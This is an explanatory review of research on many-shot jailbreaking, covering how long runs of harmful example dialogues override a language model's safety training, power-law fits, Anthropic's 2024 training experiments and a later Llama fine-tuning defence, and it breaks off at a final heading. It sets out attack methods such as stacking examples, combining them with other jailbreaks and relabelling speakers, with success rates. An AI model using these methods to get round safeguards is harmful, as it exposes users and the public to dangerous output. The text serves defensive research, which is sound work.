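# Training language models to resist harmful context while keeping their ability to learn from examples

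## How examples in a prompt can override safety training

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), outputs one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, then train it further to act as an assistant that helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. Both stages of training change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

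Even after safety training, the prompt strongly influences how a model behaves. Users can get a model to do a new task without retraining it by putting worked examples before their question. If an attacker instead includes a long run of examples in which an assistant gives harmful answers, the model may answer a final request it would otherwise have refused. Since 2024, researchers have looked for ways to block this harmful use while keeping the ordinary one, which is difficult because both seem to rely on the same ability.

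### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or behaviour from its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates it with translation. Given the prompt "bread: pain, cheese: fromage, milk:", a capable model continues with "lait", although the prompt contains no instruction and doesn't mention French. Each worked example in the prompt, a question with its answer, is called a shot. "Few-shot" usually means a handful of these and "many-shot" means dozens to hundreds.

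The number of shots that fit in a prompt depends on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a context window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models had windows of a million tokens or more. Many-shot prompts, both harmless and harmful, became practical between those dates.

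### What safety training does, and what the examples do to it

Developers usually teach a model to refuse in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair each prompt with a response they approve of, which is a refusal if the request is dangerous, and adjust the weights to make that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a separate model scores them, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

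Both methods rely on role tags, which mark the parts of a prompt as system text (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user text or assistant text. Ackerman and Panickssery describe how these roles differ in the training data. System text is authoritative, while user text may contain anything, including typos, abuse and harmful requests. Assistant text, which is what training optimises, nearly always shows the assistant behaving well. A model trained this way has seen many harmful questions followed by refusals.

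A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt containing tens to hundreds of examples of an assistant misbehaving, followed by the request that the attacker wants answered. The model usually still refuses after a few examples, but with enough of them it continues the pattern and answers the request.

One way to think about this treats the examples as evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the odds that a model will adopt some behaviour as a sum of two terms:

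log odds after the examples = log odds before them + log likelihood ratio of the examples

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the examples if the behaviour is the right one to continue, divided by their probability if it is not. Safety training can make the first term on the right very negative, but each further example adds to the other term. The theory predicts that the probability of the behaviour will rise slowly at first, then quickly around 50%, and then level off. Bigelow and Wurgaft's group found this curve in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, by prompting it with up to 128 yes/no exchanges in the voice of personas that chat models rarely adopt, such as a psychopathic one. They fitted their formula to part of the data, and its predictions for the rest had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

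If that picture is right, the effect of safety training depends on which term it alters. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a similar formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its post-training. They concluded that the training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but had not made it harder to learn from examples. This result comes from one pair of models. In the paper's toy models, which were trained from scratch, enough further training did suppress a disfavoured behaviour even when the prompt demonstrated it, though larger models needed more. The Llama result therefore does not prove a limit on training in general.

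A model shown a harmful dialogue could learn a general rule that the assistant always complies, or something narrower about harmful requests. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this by mixing harmless exchanges with harmful ones, up to 128 in all, and then posing 1,404 harmful questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share of the examples, which would not happen if the models had simply learned to always comply. In the Llama and Gemma models, additional harmless examples made refusal more likely. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complied at a low rate throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it against long harmful prompts but have no direct evidence. The vulnerability is therefore common in fairly recent open models, but not universal.

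*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tracks a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer and token, for one fixed harmful question. As more harmful examples precede the question, the question's activations move steadily away from the region where the model refuses.

### Two measures of resistance

The obvious measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced the harmful response. The judge is normally another language model, and the rate depends on the definition of success it uses. Dai and Patel, for instance, count any response except a refusal as compliance, so a confused or useless answer counts the same as a dangerous one.

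A success rate of zero also doesn't show how close a model is to giving a harmful answer. The rate is the same whether it would take one more example or ten thousand. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) therefore also uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after n examples, averaged over many questions. A higher NLL is safer, since an NLL of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 2% and an NLL of 1 to about 37%.

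NLL measures the likelihood of one fixed wording, so a model could become less likely to produce that exact text but remain just as likely to produce an equally harmful paraphrase. Papers also compute NLL differently. Anil and colleagues sum the values for all the tokens in an answer, which gives totals in the hundreds for long answers, while Ackerman and Panickssery report the average per token, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

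### The power law

Anthropic's 2024 experiments on many-shot jailbreaks found that the NLL of a harmful response falls with the number of examples along a regular curve:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

In this formula, n is the number of shots. C sets the height of the curve, which reflects how strongly the model resists when there are few examples. The exponent α sets how fast further examples reduce that resistance. As n grows, the first part of the formula shrinks towards zero and the NLL approaches its floor, K.

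When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the line's intercept (its height) and α sets its slope (its steepness). When K is positive, the line bends and flattens out. The formula has no value at n = 0, so the height at one shot has to stand in for the model's behaviour with no examples.

The three constants behave differently. If, for illustration, K = 0 and the jailbreak succeeds once the NLL falls to 1, the attacker needs C^(1/α) shots.

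| C | α | K | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | about 100 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | about 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 0.3 | above 1 | no number suffices |

Doubling C makes the attack ten times longer, which delays it but doesn't prevent it. Ackerman and Panickssery equate 256 shots with about 32,000 tokens, or 125 tokens per shot. At that rate, 1,000 shots take up 125,000 tokens, well within a million-token window. With the flatter slope, the attack would need a million shots, or 125 million tokens, far more than the 10-million-token windows that Anil and colleagues cite as the upper end of the range. The flatter slope would therefore stop this attack as long as windows stay below 125 million tokens.

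It would not necessarily stop a combined attack. Anil and colleagues found that some other jailbreaking methods, added to the examples, can lower the intercept. In the illustration, an addition that halves C from 4 to 2 cuts the million shots to about 1,000, because with a shallow slope every change in height moves the crossing point a very long way. Only a slope of zero, or a floor above the threshold, makes the number of shots irrelevant. With α = 0 the NLL never moves from its starting value. With K above 1 it falls for a while and then stays above the line however long the prompt becomes. (An attacker might of course find a method that lowers the floor as well. The formula gives no protection against that.)

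A defence that raises only the intercept therefore delays the attack, while one that flattens the slope completely or raises the floor high enough stops it at every length. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart in short tests. Take two invented curves, one with C = 4, α = 0.1 and K = 0, and the other with C = 2, α = 0.25 and K = 2. From 1 to 50 shots they never differ by more than 0.07, but the curve with K = 0 reaches an NLL of 1 at about a million shots and the one with K = 2 never does. An evaluation that ends at 50 shots would have to be very precise to show whether a defence stops the attack or only delays it.

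Other formulas fit about as well as the power law. When Arora and colleagues compared it with three alternatives on seven instruction-tuned models, the average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The law is therefore a reasonable summary of the measured range, but much less trustworthy a thousand times beyond it. The NLL threshold of 1 is also uncertain. It matches Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate that jailbreaks began at around 1.0 per token on one of their datasets, but they interpolated that estimate from a few measurements.

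### What a defence should leave intact

The difficulty is stopping the attack without making the model less useful. A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, has an attack success rate of zero. A developer could also shorten the context window until hundreds of examples no longer fit. Anthropic called this the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but was reluctant to do it because users would no longer be able to use long inputs.

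A model trained to resist harmful context should still learn from harmless examples, use long documents, follow instructions, and answer harmless requests that look harmful. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. An example is declining to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which is a question about computers. Studies in this area often use four benchmarks.

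| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge, through multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects |
| MT-Bench | Conversation and instruction following over several turns, with a language model as judge |
| XSTest | Over-refusal, through safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, with truly unsafe prompts for contrast |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal, through harmless requests that look toxic, alongside toxic ones that a model should refuse |

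None of the four benchmarks measures in-context learning directly, and MMLU is the most likely to mislead. Models answer its questions from knowledge they learned in training. Evaluators often put five solved questions in the prompt, but these mainly show the format. A model that had lost most of its ability to learn from examples could still recall the correct answers.

There is evidence that fine-tuning can weaken some abilities while leaving others almost intact. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuning models on new material barely changed their MMLU scores but lowered their scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by about 8 to 15 points. Skills that had gained more from post-training tended to lose more. There is less evidence about learning from context. *New News* (2025) reports that in most training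 runs, as models learned a set of news items through fine-tuning, they became worse at using the same items when the prompt supplied them, though longer training often reversed this. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning models to perform better without examples in the prompt made them perform worse with examples. None of this work concerned jailbreak defences, but many of those defences also involve fine-tuning.

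A proper check needs a task that the model cannot do without the examples. Ackerman and Panickssery use strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of the words "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. Bigelow and colleagues include a task in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences are swapped, so a model relying on prior knowledge gives the wrong answer. Plotting performance on such tasks against the number of shots gives a slope for harmless examples that can be compared with the slope for harmful ones.

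A flat harmless line at a high NLL means that the examples no longer help, but at a low NLL it may only mean that the model already does the task well. There may also be a limit on how far the harmful and harmless slopes can separate. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary question-answering tasks follow power laws of the same form as the jailbreaks, and they warn that if the same internal circuits produce both, it may be hard to protect a model without weakening its general in-context learning.

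## Anthropic's 2024 experiments on many-shot jailbreaks

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced the many-shot jailbreak on 2 April 2024, after briefing other developers in confidence. The full study by Anil and colleagues appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Besides the power law, it includes early attempts to remove the weakness by training. These all fell short because, although the retrained models resisted more strongly at first, further harmful examples still weakened their resistance at about the same rate as before.

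Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The others used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 2 70B from Meta, and Mistral 7B. All five models date from 2023, so the attack success rates don't carry over to 2026 models. The results on training remain more relevant, because they show how a standard training method changes the curve.

### How often the attack worked

Anil and colleagues used three sets of questions. The first contained four categories of requests for help with things that AI companies' usage policies forbid. The second contained yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, where the harmful response was to claim the trait. The third contained 568 innocent questions on subjects such as Cantonese opera and buying a guitar, where the harmful response was an insult. For the first set, a version of Claude 2.0 prompted with about a dozen labelled cases classified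 whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

The share of harmful responses from Claude 2.0 on the first set rose as follows.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | under 1% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
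| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The paper somewhat oversimplifies its Claude 2.0 results when it says that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. At 205 shots, the most in the table, Claude 2.0 still refused between a quarter and three fifths of the dangerous requests. The attack was more consistent on the other two sets. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than 90% of the time at 256 shots, and all five models claimed psychopathic traits nearly every time once the prompt held about 128 examples. On the insults, even a few examples could be harmful, since the attack already succeeded more than half the time at around 8 shots.

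The longest prompts for the dangerous requests were nearly 70,000 tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau. The evidence is less clear for discriminatory answers, which rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 shots. The rates move in steps of about 0.4 points, which suggests about 256 questions per category, so a three-point difference could be chance. Rates in the other three categories were still clearly rising.

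A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best attack HarmBench's developers had tried on that model succeeded 2% of the time.

One experiment tested whether the examples had to match the topic of the final question. When every example came from the discrimination category and the final question was about deception, the attack failed. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with matching examples. In most other categories, a mismatch lowered the success rate, but the rate still rose with the number of examples. Claude 2.0 seems to have generalized much more broadly from varied examples than from narrow ones.

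### Why protection might cost in-context learning

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking was ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful examples. One reason was that harmless tasks followed similar power laws, which they measured on six public question-answering datasets, including one of trivia questions and one of logic problems.

Among several sizes of model in the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful response, because their power laws had larger exponents. This is expected if larger models learn better from context and the attack works through in-context learning. It is also worrying, because help from larger models would be the most dangerous.

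The pattern doesn't hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues found a formula that fitted two ordinary benchmarks well, one on common misconceptions and one on school mathematics. In this formula, model size changes the height of the curve but not the exponent. The formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. Their announcement therefore claims only that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning "at least on some tasks".

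The paper also offers a simplified mathematical model of how such curves could arise. Suppose that the network condenses each example i into a vector vᵢ. An attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier in the prompt, then averages these vectors:

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The rest of the network sees only this average and the final question. As n grows, hₙ settles towards the mean of all possible examples, with random deviations of a size proportional to 1/√n. The probability that the attack succeeds is some smooth function of hₙ, so it can be expanded around the mean. The first-order term is proportional to the deviation and averages out to zero. The second-order term depends on the square of the deviation, which shrinks as 1/n. This leaves

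expected success with n examples ≈ limit + constant / n

which approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. If the limit isn't zero, the NLL follows a curve with the same exponent.

This derivation doesn't depend on what the examples are about, so harmful and harmless tasks should both produce power laws. But the toy model always gives the same exponent, while the measured exponents differ between models. The researchers left testing whether real networks behave this way to later work.

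The researchers' warning that protection may weaken in-context learning holds only if the same circuits produce both the jailbreak and ordinary learning from examples. Both follow the same kind of curve, but that is fairly weak evidence that they share a mechanism, especially since Arora and colleagues found that several other formulas fit about as well. The curves for harmless tasks also came from the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, while those for harmful tasks came from finished chat models.

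In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues later tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that context length mattered most. Even repeated examples or random filler text could get past a model's safety training. If that is right, some of the effect comes from safety behaviour weakening in long prompts regardless of their content, and a developer might fix that part without affecting in-context learning. In May 2026, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* said that earlier work had not explained the mechanism, and proposed its own explanation.

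### More of the usual safety training

The simplest fix would be for developers to do more of the training they already do. To test whether it would work, Anil and colleagues fitted the power law at several points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using the insult questions, and during ordinary reinforcement learning, using the insult and deception questions.

Both kinds of training raised the intercept, and neither lowered the exponent.

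The intercept rose so much during reinforcement learning that the researchers checked whether the rise was an artefact. Reinforcement learning can change how sharply a model concentrates probability on its most likely continuations, which would shift the NLL of a given text even if the model still ranked continuations in the same order. To see how much this could matter, they rescaled Claude 2.0's predictions at six settings. The best setting lowered the intercept by only a small amount compared with the rise during training, so most of the improvement seems to have been real.

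### Training on the attack itself

The next defence was adversarial fine-tuning, which included the attack in the training data. Each training prompt contained one to ten examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations. In all eight, the model was trained to give a good final answer. A model that fully learned this would answer well no matter what came before the question. The longest run used about a billion tokens of training data.

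The researchers then tested prompts with up to 30 examples. As training went on, the intercept for harmful answers rose, while the exponent stayed about the same. This held whether the harmful example answers followed harmful questions or innocent ones.

The test prompts were up to three times as long as the longest training prompt, but the reported curves don't support blaming the failure on this difference. The curves moved up as a whole and kept their slope, which means that extra harmful examples still helped the attacker at lengths the model had trained on. If the training had worked up to ten examples and then broken down, the curves would have been flat at first and steep afterwards.

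For the third defence, the team used reinforcement learning on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. They replaced the part of the normal prompt mixture meant to teach harmlessness with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. Some of these attacks succeeded at first, and the preference model, which scores the responses, then penalised the harmful answers. This trains the model on its own failures, which supervised fine-tuning does not. Even so, the intercept again rose and the exponent again stayed the same. Devoting up to half of the prompt mixture to the attacks made no qualitative difference.

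The floor K, which could also have stopped the attack by rising, did not move significantly during either kind of training.

The direction was the same in every run, which is substantial evidence that training moves the intercept and leaves the slope unchanged. But the paper gives no error bars, and small changes in slope matter a lot here. In the earlier illustration with C = 4 and an exponent of 0.1, lowering the exponent to 0.09 changes the NLL at 30 shots by less than 4%, which would be easy to miss on a plot, yet it more than quadruples the number of shots the attacker needs. The experiments therefore rule out a large flattening of the curve, but not a small one that would be useful in practice.

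In the paper, Anil and colleagues also measure these defences only by NLL and report no attack success rates for the retrained models. Their evidence about what the models wrote is a statement in the announcement that fine-tuning "merely delayed" the jailbreak and that harmful outputs eventually appeared. They don't say how many examples this took.

The analysis of Llama 3.1 8B by Arora and colleagues agrees with Anthropic's result. They suggest that developers may spend too little computing power on this stage compared with the original training. Their toy models also suggest that the choice of method matters. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, changed more than the starting probabilities, but it also reduced the probability of the behaviour it was supposed to favour.

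Anthropic's team wrote that qualitative changes to the training process might work better, though probably not without unintended damage elsewhere. Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope by fine-tuning a small Llama model, which the next section covers.

### When good examples stopped helping

Normally, a prompt full of good answers makes another good answer more likely, as with any other task. In the same experiments, this stopped being true after enough targeted fine-tuning. The slope for good answers fell to roughly zero, both when the example questions were harmless and when they were harmful but the example answers were safe.

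Anil and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had already learned what good answers look like. It had seen a vast number of them during fine-tuning, so a few more in the prompt added no information. On this interpretation, the model has not lost its ability to learn from examples.

A more worrying interpretation is that the model had become less responsive to examples. This is plausible because the correct final answer in all eight combinations was a good one, whatever the examples contained, so a model could do well in training by ignoring them. If this tendency carried over to other tasks, examples that a user supplied to show a preferred format or teach an unfamiliar task would have less effect than before.

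The strongest evidence against a general loss of responsiveness to examples is that the defence failed. Harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely, at about the same rate as before the fine-tuning. A model that no longer responded to examples would have resisted the attack. The level of the harmless curve also supports the researchers' reading, since the curve went flat in the supervised runs without good answers becoming less likely.

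After reinforcement learning, the slope for good answers also went to about zero, but the NLL of those answers rose, meaning that the model now assigned them a lower probability. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had given the model its own way of answering, which differed from the texts they used for evaluation. This is a reasonable explanation for the rise, but it doesn't account for the flat slope. The examples in the prompt were of the same kind as the evaluation texts, so a model that still learned readily from harmless examples should have moved back towards their style as more were added, and the NLL should have fallen. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the model less responsive to harmless examples, at least in matters of style. This is only a hint, because the prompts contained a few dozen examples at most and the results have no error bars.

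The data don't show which of the two readings is right, because every test used the same kind of material as the training. The researchers wanted the model to keep its ability to process long contexts, but they measured only the probability it assigned to good and bad answers to questions like those in its training set. They had tested the base model on the six unrelated question-answering datasets, but they report no such test on the retrained models. They could have settled the question by testing the model, before and after fine-tuning, on a task it can do only with the help of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery later included a test of this sort for their own defence.

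Anthropic also never observed the trade-off it warned about. Observing it would require lowering a model's harmful slope and then measuring how its ordinary learning had changed. None of Anthropic's training runs lowered that slope, so the trade-off remains a conjecture.

### Whether a higher intercept is enough

Anil and colleagues accept that a defence that moves only the intercept "might suffice" for deployed models with a bounded context window, because the attacker could run out of room before the attack succeeds.

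They object that an attacker can push the intercept back down. They combined the many-shot attack with an older jailbreak that exploits the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. On requests about illegal or regulated goods, the combination produced more harmful responses than the examples alone at every length they tried. On HarmBench, combining the examples with other attacks raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%. An attacker with a good second method could therefore undo much of the gain from training.

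Changes in formatting had a similar effect. When the researchers relabelled the speakers in the dialogue, this changed the intercept but not the slope, and the attack seemed somewhat more effective. They suspected that safety training had covered the unfamiliar format less well.

Other combinations were less successful. Adding a string of text that an optimisation procedure had found to weaken refusals made harmful answers far more likely when the prompt contained no examples, but had much less effect in longer prompts, so the effects of combined jailbreaks don't simply add up. The researchers report no combined attacks on the models they had trained specifically to resist many-shot prompts. The experiments therefore show that a second method can shrink the margin, but not whether it could have eliminated the margin that targeted training had created.

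Even without a second attack, the margin shrinks as developers lengthen context windows, and a larger successor may learn faster from the examples. A developer that relied on the intercept would have to measure it again for each longer window and each new model. In the announcement, Anil and colleagues report more success with classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model.

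## Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on long attacks and harmless examples

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result in 2025. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on attack prompts that ended in safe replies, harmful examples affected the model much less, and in some tests hardly at all. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's 2024 study, and the new paper builds its attacks the same way. The main differences are that it uses a small open model and trains it on much longer attacks, along with some harmless tasks that the model could solve only by learning from examples.

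### Real and imitation role tags

If users could type a chat service's real role tags, they could insert a fake conversation that looks exactly like a real one to the model. Input sanitization prevents this by removing the tags from user text. An attacker can still write a fake dialogue, but has to label the speakers with ordinary text, and the dialogue stays inside a single user message.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested each attack both with the real role tags, as if there were no sanitization, and with randomly chosen imitation tags, the only kind an attacker can use after sanitization.

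Sanitization only works if the developer controls the prompt. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama can write the whole prompt, including the role tags. Fine-tuning still protects the model in that case, until someone undoes it with further training.

### The training data

The training set had about 4,000 examples, the point at which more data stopped helping in pilot runs. The attacks came from a set of insults, with 8 to 65 shots per prompt, and a set of harmful requests, with 8 to 49. The researchers built 24 attacks for each number of shots, so if they used every number in those ranges, attacks made up about 2,400 of the 4,000 examples. Half the attacks had real role tags, and half had imitation tags that varied from prompt to prompt. Every attack ended with the reply the model should have given, which was a refusal or an answer without insults.

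The rest of the data was harmless. It included ordinary conversations of varying length, as well as number-sequence tasks in which the user's message contained solved examples and the model had to produce the next answer.

The training loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the text it is supposed to write. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, so any text that counts towards it becomes more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery counted every assistant reply in the ordinary conversations, but only the final, safe reply in the attacks. The earlier assistant replies in an attack are the harmful examples, and counting them would have trained the model to write them. Those examples are still in the model's context when it predicts the final reply, so it can learn how to respond to them without learning to imitate them.

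The number tasks had the same layout as the imitation-tag attacks, but their correct replies depended on the examples. A model that ignored all examples could have done well in Anthropic's fine-tuning but would have failed the number tasks.

The researchers updated all the model's layers in a single pass through the data, at a low learning rate. They trained on at most about 33 million tokens, assuming every example filled the 8,192 tokens they took to be the model's limit. That is roughly a thirtieth of Anthropic's longest run, so more training does not explain the better result.

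### Flatter slopes and safer answers

The researchers tested the model on four sets of questions: the insults, the harmful requests used in training, and two other sets of harmful requests. They measured the NLL of harmful answers with 0 to 48 examples in the prompt.

On all four sets, the untuned model's NLL fell as the number of examples grew. Imitation tags alone made the slope significantly flatter. Fine-tuning flattened it further and often eliminated it. Combining the two worked best because it also raised the NLL itself.

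The researchers then had the models reply to 100 attacks from each set at the maximum length, which was 28 shots for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the others. They used two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, to judge whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the share of replies judged appropriate, as a range where the two judges differed.

| Test set | Real tags, untuned | Real tags, fine-tuned | Imitation tags, untuned | Imitation tags, fine-tuned |
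|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 54–56% | 98% | 99% | 97–98% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 78–79% | 96% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% | 27–46% | 98–99% |

The results on the second and third sets of harmful requests are the most encouraging, because the training attacks came from other collections and what the model learned still carried over. The largest change was in how often the model insulted the user, which fell from nearly every reply before fine-tuning to almost none after it.

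With 100 attacks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The models also always produced the most probable next token, whereas a deployed model usually samples from several likely ones. An attacker who can submit the same prompt many times might therefore get a harmful answer that this test would miss.

### Why the slope moved this time

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to the imitation tags in their training data. They write that without the tags, the fine-tuned model doesn't generalize beyond its training set. They give no slopes for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the tags contributed.

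Attacks with imitation tags might plausibly help because the model can learn from them that a dialogue inside a user message is not a record of its own behaviour. The imitation tags kept changing, so the model couldn't simply memorise a few suspicious labels. When an attack uses real tags, nothing in the format separates the fake turns from real ones, so the model has to learn not to continue harmful behaviour that looks like its own. A model trained on both kinds of attack may learn a rule that covers both, such as judging the last request on its own merits.

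But a failure to generalize doesn't explain Anthropic's results, because those models kept their slopes at prompt lengths and on kinds of question they had trained on. Imitation tags might explain why Llama's resistance spread to new material, but not why Anthropic's models stayed vulnerable to what they had already seen in training.

The judged replies are also inconclusive. On all three sets of harmful requests, the untuned model already resisted nearly every attack with imitation tags, so there was almost no room for improvement. The fine-tuned model did much better on insults, where there was more room to improve, but it had trained on insults with both kinds of tag.

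The length of the training attacks could matter more. Anthropic trained on attacks with at most ten examples, which often fail to make a model answer harmful requests, and training has little to correct when the model already gives the right reply. Llama was trained on attacks long enough to work, so its training had much more to correct. The tests also favoured Llama, because they stopped at 48 examples and its training attacks had reached 49 and 65, while Anthropic tested on attacks up to three times as long as those in its training.

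Model size is another possible cause. Anthropic found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful examples, so a model with 8 billion parameters may be easier to protect. Separating these explanations would require training the same model on short and long attacks, with and without imitation tags, and comparing the four slopes. Repeating this on a larger model would show whether size matters too.

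The studies also found different effects from sanitization. When Anthropic's team relabelled the speakers, the slope stayed the same and the attack seemed, if anything, more effective. Imitation tags made the attack on Llama much less effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this is partly because their model was too weak to parse the unfamiliar tags. If so, part of the protection came from the model's failure to understand the attack, and a more capable model would not have that protection. They expect fine-tuning to have a larger advantage over sanitization in larger models.

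### Learning from examples after fine-tuning

To check whether the fine-tuned model could still learn from its prompt, Ackerman and Panickssery used the parity task described earlier, in which the model turns sixteen ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens". They gave it between 1 and 64 solved examples and no instructions. In earlier trials, scores had risen with the number of examples up to a point, so the task measures learning from the prompt. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the untuned one.

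This is better evidence than Anthropic had, and it rules out the worst outcome, a model that no longer uses examples at all. But it comes from only one task, which is a fairly easy test of learning from examples. The model already associates 1 with odd and 0 with even, so the examples mainly have to show which familiar rule to apply. A task with arbitrary or swapped labels would require the model to learn a rule that contradicts its existing associations.

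The parity task also resembles the number sequences in the training data. The model could have learned to follow examples made of digits and ignore examples made of dialogue, which would be enough to pass this test and resist the attacks.

The fine-tuning taught the model not to continue the behaviour of an assistant shown in the prompt when that behaviour was harmful. The ability most at risk is probably copying harmless behaviour from such an assistant, since it is the closest to what the attack exploits. For example, a user might supply twenty sample exchanges in which an assistant answers customers in a particular tone, and want the model to continue in that tone. The parity task doesn't measure whether the model became less likely to do this. Testing the model on harmless personas or unusual answer formats, and plotting the results against the number of examples, would be more informative.

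### Refusals and conversation

On 200 harmless and 200 toxic requests from OR-Bench, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original model did. It also refused slightly more of the toxic ones, although that difference could be chance. The gain in safety therefore did not come from refusing more requests overall.

The MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.57 points to a gain of 0.33.

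MT-Bench conversations last only two turns, so the researchers also tested replies at the end of long conversations. They showed the judges a reply from each model, in both orders, and asked which reply was more appropriate.

| Preceding conversation | Preferred fine-tuned | Preferred untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with refusals, set 1 | 48–52% | 29–36% |
| Harmful requests with refusals, set 2 | 67–70% | 11–15% |
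| Unrelated harmless exchanges | 20–23% | 52–59% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 18–22% | 53% |

The judges liked the fine-tuned model's refusals, which addressed the particular request, whereas the untuned model gave a stock sentence. But in harmless conversations they preferred the untuned model by more than two to one. The most realistic of these conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. It had probably picked up the plainer style of the conversations it trained on, and they expect that training on a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations would reduce the problem.

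They are somewhat reassured that the judges found no significant difference when rating each reply separately. On the Chatbot Arena conversations, though, GPT-4's approval fell from 78% to 69%, and the confidence interval extends to a drop of 21 points. A hundred replies were too few to rule out a real decline.

### Approaches that the researchers abandoned

Before settling on fine-tuning alone, Ackerman and Panickssery tried using activation steering to mark who had written each part of the prompt. Activation steering adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They hoped a suitable vector would help the model tell the user's text from its own, whatever labels the attacker used.

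They tried a vector from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing, and two others based on the difference between user and assistant text. They varied the layer and the strength, but every version was either too weak to stop the attack or also disrupted normal use of the prompt. Anthropic's team had feared this trade-off, although a crude intervention could disrupt both the attack and normal use even if the two relied on separate circuits.

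They then added the vectors during fine-tuning so that the model could learn what they meant. They also tried random vectors and vectors that training adjusted. None reliably beat fine-tuning alone. They also tried first training the model on exercises that required it to read the marks, such as repeating only the tokens marked as the assistant's. The model learned to do this perfectly, but the skill didn't help it refuse many-shot attacks.

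In another variant, the researchers counted some of the fake assistant's harmful replies towards the loss. They expected the model to learn to separate the fake assistant, which continues the pattern, from the real one, which refuses. The slopes became very flat, and the checks on the model's replies and other abilities looked good. But the researchers dropped this variant because it trains the model to predict harmful answers, and they decided that the risk of teaching it to behave that way was too great.

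### How long the protection might last

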